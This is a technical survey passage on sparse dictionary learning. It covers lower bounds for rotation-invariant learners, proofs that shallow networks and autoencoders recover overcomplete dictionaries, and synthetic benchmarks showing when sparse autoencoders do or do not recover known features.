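The product-network theorem requires m to be at least 8σ² ln(2d/δ). With σ² = 1, d = 1,024 and δ = 0.01, m must be at least 98, so the theorem does not cover m = 1 or m = 9. At m = 100, the theorem limits the product network's error to about 0.001, while every rotation-invariant learner has an expected error of at least 0.0099.

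Simulations with d = 1,024 agreed with both bounds. An earlier draft, *The downside of rotation invariance in neural net training* (2024), lists the other settings as m = 100 and σ = ½. With these settings, the rotation-invariant bound is about 0.0025. Gradient descent and ridge regression reached that bound but did not beat it. The multiplicative updates did much better than their guarantee of about 0.00035. Gaussian inputs gave nearly identical curves.

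All these iterative methods minimize the same loss and, if training continues, converge to the same noisy least-squares solution, but they take different paths to it. Gradient descent learns the signal and the noise at the same rate. The multiplicative update passes very close to e₁ and then moves away as it fits the noise, so its advantage depends on stopping at the right time.

Treating the coordinates separately can also make a sparse feature harder to learn. The optimizer Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far. This speeds up the weights with small gradients, which here are the ones that can fit only noise, so Adagrad's path curves away from the sparse solution. Warmuth and colleagues report the same bias away from sparsity for Adam, which also rescales each weight separately, but they derive the path only for Adagrad.

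The product network also loses its advantage under *natural gradient descent*, a method whose path doesn't depend on how the weights are written. Splitting each weight into two factors therefore doesn't change the path, and the lower bound applies again.

### Yes-or-no labels

Classification labels are noisy even without added noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that are +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) and −1 otherwise, where w has k nonzero entries and the inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors. If the training data listed these probabilities, any d linearly independent samples would determine w. With sampled labels, the expected loss of every rotation-invariant learner exceeds the optimum by at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, where n is the number of training samples.

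For a product network stopped at the right time, Ghosh and colleagues state an upper bound on the order of (k log d)/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 1, this is smaller than d/n by a factor of about 145, ignoring constants. Their theorem does not quite establish this rate, because its bound on the squared distance to w also includes terms that do not shrink as n grows. One of these terms is about 0.03 when w has length 1. In simulations with d = 50, k = 5 and n = 1,000, the product network reached a lower validation error than ordinary logistic regression.

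### When the coordinate axes matter

The lower bounds matter when the given coordinates are informative. In a table of medical measurements, for example, a diagnosis might depend on three columns out of a thousand. A rotation-invariant learner cannot use that fact, because its predictions would be the same if a rotation had mixed all the columns.

Suppose the inputs are rotationally symmetric and the label is v·x plus noise, where v is a direction drawn uniformly from the sphere. Some choice of axes always makes v sparse, but the learner isn't given those axes. Because v is uniform, the averaging argument applies to every learner, so a product network has no advantage and no learner can benefit from sparsity.

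The sparse coding model differs in that its inputs are sparse in a hidden basis. The input is x = As, where the coefficients s are independent and sparse, and the label is s₁ plus noise. If the dictionary A is complete, independent component analysis can find its features from the inputs alone. This method is rotation-invariant, since rotating the data rotates the directions it finds. A learner could use those directions to compute the coefficients, then train a product network on them. The whole procedure would still be rotation-invariant but could exploit the sparsity. This is consistent with the lower bound, which requires rotationally symmetric inputs.

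Warmuth and colleagues give a simpler example of the same exception. If the first coordinate has twice the scale of the others, e₁ is the first principal component of the inputs. An algorithm that uses the first principal component as its weight vector is rotation-invariant and predicts the label x₁ without error. It fails if the inputs are rotated while the label remains x₁.

Real images are not rotationally symmetric either, so an ordinary network might be able to exploit their structure. To test this, Warmuth and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel pictures of clothing. The networks classified 85% of the test images correctly, whether the first layer was fully connected or used product weights. The researchers then added another 784 pixels of pure noise to each image. The product network stayed at 85%, but the fully connected network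 fell to 71%.

The learned weights reflected the difference. For each first-layer neuron, Warmuth and colleagues took the largest weight on an image pixel and the largest on a noise pixel. In the product network, these averaged 0.0182 for image pixels and 0.0025 for noise pixels. In the fully connected network, the averages were much closer, at 0.0627 and 0.0568. The training set had 60,000 images, far more than the number of inputs, so the theorem does not apply here, but the fully connected network still had trouble ignoring irrelevant coordinates. The experiment did not test whether it could find a hidden sparse basis.

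### Nonlinear labels that depend on one direction

In a *single-index model*, the label depends on x only through one projection z = v·x, and this dependence can be nonlinear or noisy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?*, studied how many samples a two-layer network needs to find v when the inputs are standard Gaussian.

The answer depends on the *generative exponent* p. This is the smallest order p ≥ 1 for which the Hermite polynomial He_p(z), averaged over samples with the same label, is nonzero for at least one label. For y = z², samples with label 4 have z = 2 or −2. Over these samples, He₁(z) = z averages to 0 but He₂(z) = z² − 1 averages to 3, so p = 2.

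For y = z²exp(−z²), p is 4. The odd orders vanish because z and −z have the same label. The second order vanishes because almost every possible label corresponds to two values of z², one above 1 and one below, and their contributions to the average of z² − 1 cancel exactly.

The generative exponent can be smaller than the information exponent because its definition lets the learner transform the labels first. For y = He₄(z), the information exponent under squared loss is 4, so plain online SGD needs about d³ samples. But the generative exponent is only 2, as it is for every non-constant even polynomial, and other gradient-based methods need only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. One such method takes two gradient steps on the same batch, which in effect transforms the labels.

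To learn a general direction, statistical-query algorithms need about d^(p/2) samples, and at least d. Chen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can match this rate up to logarithmic factors for every p. Their method averages each neuron's gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of its weights, similar to the smoothing used for a single neuron without labels. It needs an activation function whose Hermite expansion has no low-order terms, so the experimenter must know p. In simulations with p = 4 and d between 37 and 122, the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

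If v has only k nonzero entries, at unknown positions, and k is well below √d, about kᵖ samples are enough. Chen and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for statistical-query algorithms. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and p = 4, the number of samples falls from d² = 100 million to k⁴ = 10,000. The logarithmic factors in the two theorems shrink this 10,000-fold reduction to about 40-fold, ignoring constants. If k is above √d, the lower bound returns to about d^(p/2), and for p ≥ 2 sparsity no longer reduces the rate.

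The method for learning a sparse direction v uses d neurons, with neuron j starting along coordinate axis j. The perturbations of neuron j are random directions with k nonzero entries, one of which is always entry j. For k of the neurons, entry j is also nonzero in v, so all their perturbations share at least one coordinate with v. Without this rule, a random perturbation would overlap with v with a probability of only about k²/d, and the method would need d/k² times as many samples. The algorithm needs only two steps. In each step, it keeps the k largest entries of each neuron's averaged gradient, picks the neuron with the strongest result and copies that result to all the others.

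A fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian weights does not benefit from sparsity in this way. Because the inputs are rotationally symmetric, its expected error is the same for a sparse v as for any other direction.

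## Shallow networks proved to recover many features

A network with one hidden layer can store a whole dictionary, with one feature in the weights of each hidden unit, and compute all the coefficients in a single pass. Proofs that such networks learn many features at once therefore usually begin with the conditions under which that pass gives the right answer.

### Thresholding as a sparse coder

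Hidden unit i applies a ReLU to wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight vector and bᵢ its *bias*. Suppose that training has already succeeded, so that wᵢ = aᵢ. Without noise, the projection is

aᵢ·x = sᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ·aⱼ)sⱼ.

The sum is interference from the other active features. It can't vanish for every unit if the dictionary is overcomplete. The *coherence* c of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different features. Papers often write it as μ/√d to compare it with the typical overlap of random directions.

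With zero bias, the layer's output is far from sparse. A proof in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the fact that a feature that is active alone activates every unit whose weights have a positive inner product with it. For random features, that is about half of the units. A negative bias suppresses these weak responses.

Suppose that k features are active and all their coefficients equal 1. If feature i is inactive, the projection is at most kc. If it is active, the projection is at least 1 − (k − 1)c. A bias of −kc therefore gives the right support (the set of active features) for every possible data point as long as

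k < (1 + 1/c)/2.

With c = 0.05, this allows ten active features. An inactive unit's projection is then at most 0.50 and an active one's at least 0.55, so a bias of −0.5 separates them. With eleven active features the two ranges overlap, and no bias works for every point.

Typical data are easier, because interference with random signs mostly cancels. With d = 10,000, random features typically have inner products of about 0.01. If 100 of them are active with coefficients of +1 or −1, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. A cutoff of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so a given unit is wrong on fewer than one data point in a million. A ReLU would miss the negative coefficients, so proofs for this case use a *hard threshold*, which outputs the projection if its absolute value exceeds the cutoff and 0 otherwise.

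During training the weights are only approximately right. In 2017, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, worked out a bias for that case. They assumed nonnegative coefficients that lie between s_min and s_max when active, with mean s̄, and weights within a distance δ of the true features. The inner product of wᵢ with another feature is then at most c + δ, so the interference averages at most ks̄(c + δ). They set the bias to minus twice that amount. An inactive unit then fires with probability at most

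exp(−2ks̄²/(s_max − s_min)²),

and an active unit always fires if (s_max + 2s̄)(c + δ)k/(1 − δ) is below s_min. For coefficients between 1 and 2 with mean 1.5, and c = 0.01, exact weights allow almost 20 active features. An error of δ = 0.01, which is an overlap of 0.99995, reduces the number to nine.

### Convergence from a nearby start

*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) gave the first proof that a rule simple enough for a neural circuit converges to an overcomplete dictionary. The rule computes the coefficients s with a hard threshold, then moves each element wᵢ of the current dictionary W along the average of sign(sᵢ)(x − Ws). It differs from the 1996 update only in using the coefficient's sign instead of the coefficient itself.

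If the support and signs are right, the average is easy to compute. Only points that contain feature i contribute. In those points, the feature's own part of x, multiplied by the sign, is aᵢ|sᵢ|, which always points along aᵢ. The other features have independent random signs and average out. What remains is proportional to

aᵢ − (wᵢ·aᵢ)wᵢ,

plus an error of size about k/d. Since wᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1, the step points from wᵢ toward aᵢ. Arora and colleagues describe this as approximate gradient descent on an unknown convex function, the reconstruction error that one would get with the true coefficients.

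The proof requires every wᵢ to start within a small constant times 1/log d of its feature. For d = 10,000, 1/log d is 0.11, and a distance of 0.11 corresponds to an overlap of 0.994. The number of active features can be as large as a constant times √d/(μ log d), which is within a logarithmic factor of the worst-case limit (1 + 1/c)/2. The number of features must be proportional to d, and active coefficients must not be too close to zero. Each step uses mk fresh samples, up to logarithmic factors. Under these conditions, the error shrinks geometrically until it reaches about √(k/d), which is 0.03 for ten active features in 10,000 dimensions. Arora and colleagues proved a similar result for the 1996 update itself, with thresholded coefficients and an extra projection step that may only be needed for the proof.

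They obtained the starting point with a separate algorithm. It picks two samples u and v, weights every fresh sample x by (x·u)(x·v), and averages the weighted matrices xxᵀ. If u and v have exactly one active feature in common, that feature dominates the average, and the leading singular vector is close to it. The algorithm keeps this vector only if the largest singular value is large and the second is small, and repeats with new pairs until it has m different vectors. Like the spectral method for a single feature, it extracts a direction from fourth moments, but here the direction depends on which two samples were picked.

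In practice, people start from random weights or from data points. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that both often work but could not explain why. Their argument fails for a random start because a data point's projection onto a random vector gives almost no information about which features are active, so the average above no longer simplifies.

Rangamani and colleagues studied an ordinary autoencoder with ReLU units instead of a special update rule. Its weights are *tied*: the same vector wᵢ detects a feature and reconstructs it. They proved that for any weights close enough to the true dictionary, the expected gradient of the squared reconstruction error is much smaller than k/m. This is the natural scale because a unit contributes to the gradient only when it fires, which happens on about a fraction k/m of the points. The theorem requires a coherence below about 1/k². An overcomplete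 dictionary with, for example, twice as many features as dimensions cannot have a coherence far below 1/√d, so k can be at most about d^(1/4), or ten for d = 10,000.

A small gradient throughout a neighborhood is weak evidence for recovery, because gradients are also small on plateaus and near saddle points. Rangamani and colleagues ran experiments that suggested a local minimum near the true dictionary, but they did not analyze training.

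Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved that gradient descent on the reconstruction error of a tied-weight autoencoder converges to a small neighborhood of the true dictionary, provided each weight vector is rescaled to length 1 after every step. The proof assumes unlimited data and a slightly simplified gradient, and it requires the weights to start within about 1/log d of the features. With a hard threshold, it covers coefficients of either sign and up to about d/log d active features. With ReLU units, it covers only nonnegative coefficients and up to about log² d active features, which is 85 for d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

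With ReLU units, a bias of −0.3 removes interference but also lowers every active coefficient by 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues found no constant bias for which their proof worked, so they let the bias shrink toward zero as the weights improve and less suppression is needed. The shrinking may be necessary more for the proof than for the algorithm. When exactly one feature is active per point, the expected gradient step in their formula is a positive multiple of aᵢ plus a multiple of wᵢ. After rescaling, a small enough step of this form turns wᵢ toward aᵢ even if the bias stays constant.

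The remaining error comes from interference between features that are active at the same time, not from limited data. This interference distorts the coefficients, so the true dictionary may not exactly minimize the loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that if no two features have a positive inner product and the network is wide enough, the true dictionary becomes the unique optimum in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no point has more than one active feature.

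Nguyen and colleagues also tried starting weights that their theorem does not cover. The data had ten features in 784 dimensions, with exactly one active per point, and the autoencoder had ten ReLU units. They started it from a perturbed copy of the true features, from the top ten principal components, and from random weights. With little noise, the reconstruction error became low even from random weights, but the autoencoder did not recover the true features from either the random weights or the principal components. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that far larger autoencoders, trained on 256 known features, can also reconstruct well without recovering the features.

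### Contrastive learning with dense noise

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same data point (a positive pair) and different outputs for different data points. The network does not have to reconstruct its input. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) analyzes this training from small random weights on data of the form x = As + noise.

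The features are perpendicular, and there are far fewer of them than dimensions. The coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, and the noise is Gaussian in every direction. For 1,000 features in a million dimensions, with the constants in the assumptions set to 1, about two features are active per point, so the sparse part has a length of about 1.4, while the noise has a length of about 51. But along any one feature's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so an active coefficient would be obvious to anyone who knew that direction.

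Practitioners normally create the two versions of a data point by *augmentation*, which for photographs means random cropping or color changes. Without augmentation, the two versions are identical, including their noise. The noise vectors of different points are long and nearly perpendicular to each other, so they identify each point much better than the features do. Wen and Li proved that training without augmentation drives the loss close to zero but leaves the network's output for x in almost the same direction as its output for the noise alone. Changing the biases does not prevent this.

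Their augmentation flips a coin for every coordinate. One version keeps the coordinates that came up heads and the other keeps the rest, with the remaining values doubled in both. The two versions share no coordinates, so their noise is independent. A feature spread over many coordinates is still visible in both halves, which makes the features the only thing the two versions have in common. (A feature confined to a single coordinate would appear in only one of them, and the proof excludes this.)

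Training then goes through three stages.

1. The biases are zero. The units use a symmetric version of the ReLU, which is linear at zero bias, so a unit's weights along all the features grow at the same exponential rate. Its weights along the noise directions barely grow. Each unit ends the stage as a random mixture of features.
2. The biases rise. A unit now fires mainly when a feature with an unusually large share of its weights is active, and only such features keep growing.
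3. The part of the loss that separates different data points cancels the growth, and the weights settle.

Specialization therefore depends on the random initial weights. Wen and Li call a feature "lucky" for a unit if the unit's initial weight along it is more than about √(2.02 log m) times the typical size, where m is the number of features. For 1,000 features, the threshold is 3.7 times the typical size, which a Gaussian weight exceeds about once in 5,000 draws. A network therefore needs about 5,000 units to have, on average, one lucky unit per feature. The theorem requires just m^1.01 units, but it holds only for very large m. At the end of training, every unit responds to a bounded number of features, and every feature has at least one unit that responds to it alone.

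The proof covers recovery of many features at once from random weights, but Wen and Li raise the biases on a fixed schedule instead of training them by gradient descent, which simplifies the analysis. They report that on synthetic sparse data, learned biases also rise with augmentation but fall without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adding color distortion made the units of an image network respond to fewer pictures, which fits the theory.

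### Choosing how often each unit fires

In a successful autoencoder, a unit fires exactly when its feature is active, so its firing rate equals the feature's activity rate θ. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this observation. Gradient descent on the reconstruction error updates the weights but not the biases. Instead, at regular intervals, the method lowers the bias of each unit that has fired more often than its target rate and raises the bias of each unit that has almost never fired. Since the activity rates are unknown, the full method, *Group Bias Adaptation*, divides the units into groups whose targets form a geometric sequence, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%.

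The recovery theorem covers a simpler version with a single target rate p. The m features are random Gaussian vectors and may far outnumber the dimensions. Every data point has k active features with equal positive coefficients, where k stays constant as m grows. The weight vectors start at random on the sphere. If p lies in a certain range and the network is wide enough, with high probability every feature has at least one unit whose overlap with it approaches 1 after a constant number of steps.

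Chen and colleagues train each unit independently by making the network's output so small that one unit's reconstruction has no effect on the error used to update another, a technique also used for single-index models. A unit's update is then a weighted average of the data points on which it fires. If the unit starts unusually close to one feature, those points contain that feature more often than chance, so the average moves the weights toward it. At the next step, the unit fires on points that contain the feature even more often.

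The same reasoning gives the width. A unit's initial projections on the data are roughly Gaussian, so a cutoff of t standard deviations gives a firing rate of about p = exp(−t²/2). An active feature contributes only 1/√k of its own projection, because each coefficient is 1/√k. To push the unit over the cutoff, the feature's projection must be about √k·t, and the probability of such a start is about exp(−kt²/2) = pᵏ. The network therefore needs about 1/pᵏ units for every feature, or

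m/pᵏ

in total, ignoring small corrections to the exponent. The width grows exponentially with the number of active features, and experiments with 384 features showed the same pattern.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, and for fairly large k, p can range from θ to the smaller of √θ and dθ. The dθ limit applies when d is below about √m, and the range narrows as more features share fewer dimensions. For k = 3, the highest allowed rate is about m^(−2/3), so the width must be at least about m³, or about two million units for 128 features.

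Their synthetic experiments worked with far fewer. The features were random unit vectors, with three active per data point. The experimenters varied the dimension d and the target firing rate, and counted a feature as recovered if at least one unit was sufficiently aligned with it. With 128 features and 512 units, recovery was high over a wide band of firing rates above the features' activity rate, θ = 2.3%, especially when d exceeded 128. With m = 65,536 features and 262,000 units, the band was narrow when d was below √m = 256, and the firing rate had to stay close to the activity rate. Both patterns agree with the predicted range.

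Another test used 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the data points had three active features and half had 20. Chen and colleagues compared their method with a *TopK* autoencoder, which keeps the K largest activations for every input. The table gives the percentage of features that at least one unit matched with an overlap of 0.9 or more.

| Method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% |
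| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets from 50% to 0.1% | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, misspecified targets | 3.9% |

TopK did nearly as well when K suited the data. The advantage of the grouped method is that it works with a very wide range of targets, even when θ is unknown, but it failed badly when the targets were wrong.

The proof does not analyze the step that adapts the bias, because Gaussian features keep the firing rate nearly constant and the bias stays fixed. The theorem also guarantees a matching unit for each feature but does not describe the other units. In a network with m³ units, nearly all of them could match no feature, and someone who didn't already know the features would have to work out which units match one.

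### Nearby and random starts compared

| Work | Start | Dictionary | Active features per point | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Within about 1/log d of each feature, found by a separate algorithm | Overcomplete, low coherence | Up to √d/(μ log d) | Convergence, with finite data |
| Rangamani and colleagues | None; weights much closer than 1/k to the features | Overcomplete, low coherence | Up to about d^(1/4) | Small expected gradient |
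| Nguyen and colleagues | Within about 1/log d of each feature | Overcomplete, low coherence | Up to d/log d (hard threshold) or log² d (ReLU) | Convergence, with unlimited data |
| Wen and Li | Random | Perpendicular, fewer features than dimensions | About log log m | At least one pure unit per feature |
| Chen and colleagues | Random | Overcomplete, Gaussian | Constant | At least one matching unit per feature |

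The proofs that assume training starts near the right dictionary allow many active features and need only one unit per feature. They explain why a good dictionary is stable under training, but not how a network gets close to one. Both proofs for random starts rely on extra units, some of which happen to begin near the right features, and on biases that the experimenter controls. The earlier guarantees for gradient descent on the sphere also apply to random starts, but the method finds one direction at a time and requires a complete dictionary.

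None of these theorems covers an autoencoder that has about as many units as features, starts from random weights and learns its biases by gradient descent. Nguyen and colleagues' failed run, with ten units for ten features, suggests why extra width might matter. If each unit moved to the feature nearest its starting point, the ten units would reach all ten features only about 0.04% of the time, and on average between three and four features would have no unit. In a real autoencoder, each unit is trained on what the others fail to reconstruct, which could push apart units heading for the same feature. The proof for overcomplete dictionaries removes this interaction.

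## Sparse autoencoders tested against known features

Sparse autoencoders have become a common tool for studying other neural networks. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or word fragment. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these lists, hoping that each learned feature will correspond to something the language model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so direct tests of recovery use synthetic data built from known features. In these tests, sparse autoencoders have recovered anywhere from almost all of the features to almost none.

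### Superposition and the one-pass encoder

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explored a possible explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*. A network could represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The features interfere little if only a few are active at once. This is the sparse coding model x = As with an overcomplete dictionary, where x is now a list of activations. Most researchers also assume the coefficients s are never negative.

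Running Olshausen and Field's inner loop for every data point is expensive when there are hundreds of millions of them, so a sparse autoencoder replaces it with a single trained layer, the *encoder*:

ŝ = ReLU(Wx + b).

A second layer, the *decoder*, reconstructs the data point as Dŝ. The columns of D have length 1 and are the learned features. In the original version, training minimizes the average of

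‖x − Dŝ‖² + λ(ŝ₁ + ŝ₂ + …).

This is the 1996 cost function with the penalty |s|, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. But gradient descent now adjusts W and b, which all data points share, instead of each point's coefficients.

Two papers from 2023 brought the method to language models: *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. The features they reported include ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. The method spread quickly, and according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the Gemma Scope collection alone contains more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

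To avoid the shrinking that the ℓ1 penalty causes, later variants limit activity in other ways.

| Variant | How it limits activity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | An ℓ1 penalty on all outputs |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest outputs for each data point |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest outputs across a batch, with an average of k per data point |
| JumpReLU | Sets an output to zero if it is below the unit's learned threshold |
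| Matryoshka | Usually as BatchTopK, but nested parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the data by themselves |
| Matching pursuit | Selects k units one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error |

### Toy data in 2022

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether such an autoencoder finds planted features. They generated twice as many random feature directions as the data had dimensions and combined a few of them in each data point. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder could have learned other directions, because the loss rewards only good reconstruction and low activity. The learned features closely approximated the planted ones, which slightly surprised the researchers.

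Their score was the overlap between each true feature and the closest learned feature, averaged over the true features. This measure is lenient because it ignores surplus learned features, and because one learned feature can be the closest match for two true ones.

The autoencoder recovered the features when the penalty λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller λ, it could reconstruct the data well without recovering the features, and with a larger λ, too few units were active. Autoencoders with up to eight times as many units as features still recovered nearly all the features, although larger autoencoders needed a larger λ.

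On real activations, nobody knows the right λ or the number of features. Sharkey and colleagues suggested comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one, so features that appear in several dictionaries are more likely to be correct. They also tried the method on a small language model and called for further experiments because the results differed so much from those on toy data.

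### No full recovery in 3,500 runs

Alexis Plascencia ran a much larger test, with a very different outcome, in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The test followed a specification that the mathematician Lionel Levine had published as an open problem. The data have 64 dimensions and 256 random features. In the basic version, each feature is active with probability 1/32, so about eight are active at a time, and their coefficients are between 1 and 2. In other versions, some features are children that can be active only when their parent is.

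Plascencia trained plain ReLU autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty on 262,144 samples. Each run took 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set. Plascencia tested ten combinations of penalty, number of units and share of parent–child pairs, with 20 random starts for each. A run counted as a full recovery if every true feature had its own learned feature with an overlap of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 runs achieved this. Of the 51,200 features that the runs could have matched, they matched 215, or 0.42%. The median feature's overlap with its closest learned feature averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, while the closest of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.34. So training moved the learned features toward the true ones but left them far from a match.

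Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect, with a squared error of about 0.1% or less of the data's squared length, but the codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. In the setting where 256 units came closest to the true features, about 115 units were active for a typical data point, which contained only six true features.

Such dense codes make reconstruction easy. In 64 dimensions, 128 ReLU units can reconstruct every point exactly if they point along 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Only one unit in each opposite pair is active, so the code has 64 active units, and it contains no information about the true dictionary. In Plascencia's runs, the reconstruction error collapsed within a few thousand steps. The penalty term then fell extremely slowly while the learned features rotated.

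Neither longer training nor smaller batches raised the overlap much. For the best 256-unit setting, doubling the number of steps raised the median overlap from 0.727 to 0.729. These runs used the whole training set at every step, which is unusual, but ordinary training on random batches of 4,096 samples reached a median overlap of only 0.739 within about 60,000 steps and then stayed there.

Training on batches was 64 times faster, so Plascencia could use it to cover all 165 combinations in Levine's specification, which took another 3,300 runs. Again, no run achieved full recovery. A third of these runs had only 128 units, too few to match 256 features, but the others had enough. The best combination, with 512 units and no parent–child pairs, matched 4.6% of the features.

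These experiments used a single random dictionary and the oldest kind of sparse autoencoder, without the usual measures to revive units that have stopped responding. The features were also denser than in many toy experiments, with eight active in 64 dimensions. Plascencia therefore presents the result as a measurement of one training regime, not as evidence that recovery is impossible.

### Tests of other variants

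In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used an even more overcomplete dictionary, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave four sparse autoencoder variants the correct number of units and the correct average number of active units. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had an overlap above 0.8 with a learned feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active units for each data point, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

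TopK did much worse when some features were rare. When the features' activity rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, it recovered 43% of them, and the other variants recovered 7–9%. All four variants explained 71% of the variance. They mostly found the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction error.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the dictionary. The training set had a million points in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active features per point. The table gives the average overlap between true and learned features after the best one-to-one matching, when all features were equally common.

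| True features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

A random dictionary of the largest size would score roughly 0.14, so TopK had learned almost nothing about the features there. Yet TopK succeeded in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, which had twice as many features per dimension, so the number of features per dimension can't be the only thing that matters. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of active features.

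The ReLU column also shows that a plain ℓ1 penalty can work well under favorable conditions. Chen and colleagues' method, which adjusts biases to control firing rates, recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions when three were active at a time.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features differ in frequency and are correlated with one another. About two-thirds of them belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is. The autoencoders had only 4,096 units, because autoencoders for language models presumably also have fewer units than there are features.

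Each learned unit can serve as a detector for the true feature closest to it. *Precision* is the share of the unit's activations in which the feature is present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's appearances in which the unit is active. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the most common features, so the data contained the information needed to detect those features.

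Matryoshka's advantage may depend on the type of data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Matryoshka did not stand out in earlier experiments on board-game models, where the known features describe the state of the board.

### The encoder's inference gap

Even with the true dictionary, a single pass can identify active features poorly on the basic version of Plascencia's data. If the encoder's weights equal the true features, interference changes each unit's input with a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the active coefficients are between 1 and 2. With a cutoff of 0.75, the encoder would detect about seven of the eight active features but would also mark about 20 inactive ones as active.

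Any 64 of the random features are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds easily and the correct description of the data is the unique sparsest one. Finding it requires comparing combinations of features, as the 1996 inner loop did, and a one-pass encoder has no such step. Using encoder weights that differ from the features can reduce the interference somewhat but cannot remove it for every combination.

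*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* isolates this problem by keeping the learned dictionary and replacing only the encoder. Walter Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts on synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. Each data point had 40 active features, with positive or negative coefficients. After matching features between the two networks in each pair, they divided the number of units active in both by the number active in either. This ratio was only 0.49 for the ordinary encoder, although the matched features had an average overlap of 0.93. The ratio rose to 0.91 when a matching-pursuit algorithm computed the coefficients from the same dictionaries.

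They then trained an encoder that refines its coefficients in five steps. The ratio rose to 0.997, the average overlap rose to 0.999, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. The ratio and overlap compare two runs with each other, not with the true dictionary. But reconstruction was nearly exact with only 40 active features, as Hillar and Sommer's theorem would lead one to expect from a correct dictionary.

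The five-step encoder reduced agreement on real activations. For the small language model Pythia-160M, the ratio fell from 0.53 to 0.38, even though reconstruction improved. Since the encoder is now powerful enough, Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck.

Choi and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared estimated coefficients with the true ones. They kept the dictionaries of trained ReLU autoencoders fixed and solved for each point's coefficients by optimization. With 3,072 features, this raised the average correlation between true and estimated coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17 because the dictionary itself was wrong.

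Their remedy, *Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning*, removes the encoder and restores the inner loop during training. For each data point, it selects the active features with 30 steps of an ℓ1 optimization algorithm. It then recalculates their coefficients without the ℓ1 penalty, which corrects the shrinkage, and updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages similar features from being active together. Choi and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery of both features and coefficients in 16 synthetic settings, with up to 12,288 features and very unequal frequencies. However, all the features were active independently of one another, which makes recovery easier.

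On Pythia-160M activations, per-point optimization alone left 9,767 of 12,288 features unused. Recalculating the coefficients brought every feature into use, but 3,191 were near-duplicates until the researchers added the similarity penalty.

A more powerful encoder can also make recovery worse. In SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit explained the most variance but was poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features interfered more, its reconstruction improved but it recovered the true features less accurately. They concluded that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem with independent features, but they did not test correlated features or a dictionary that is too small.

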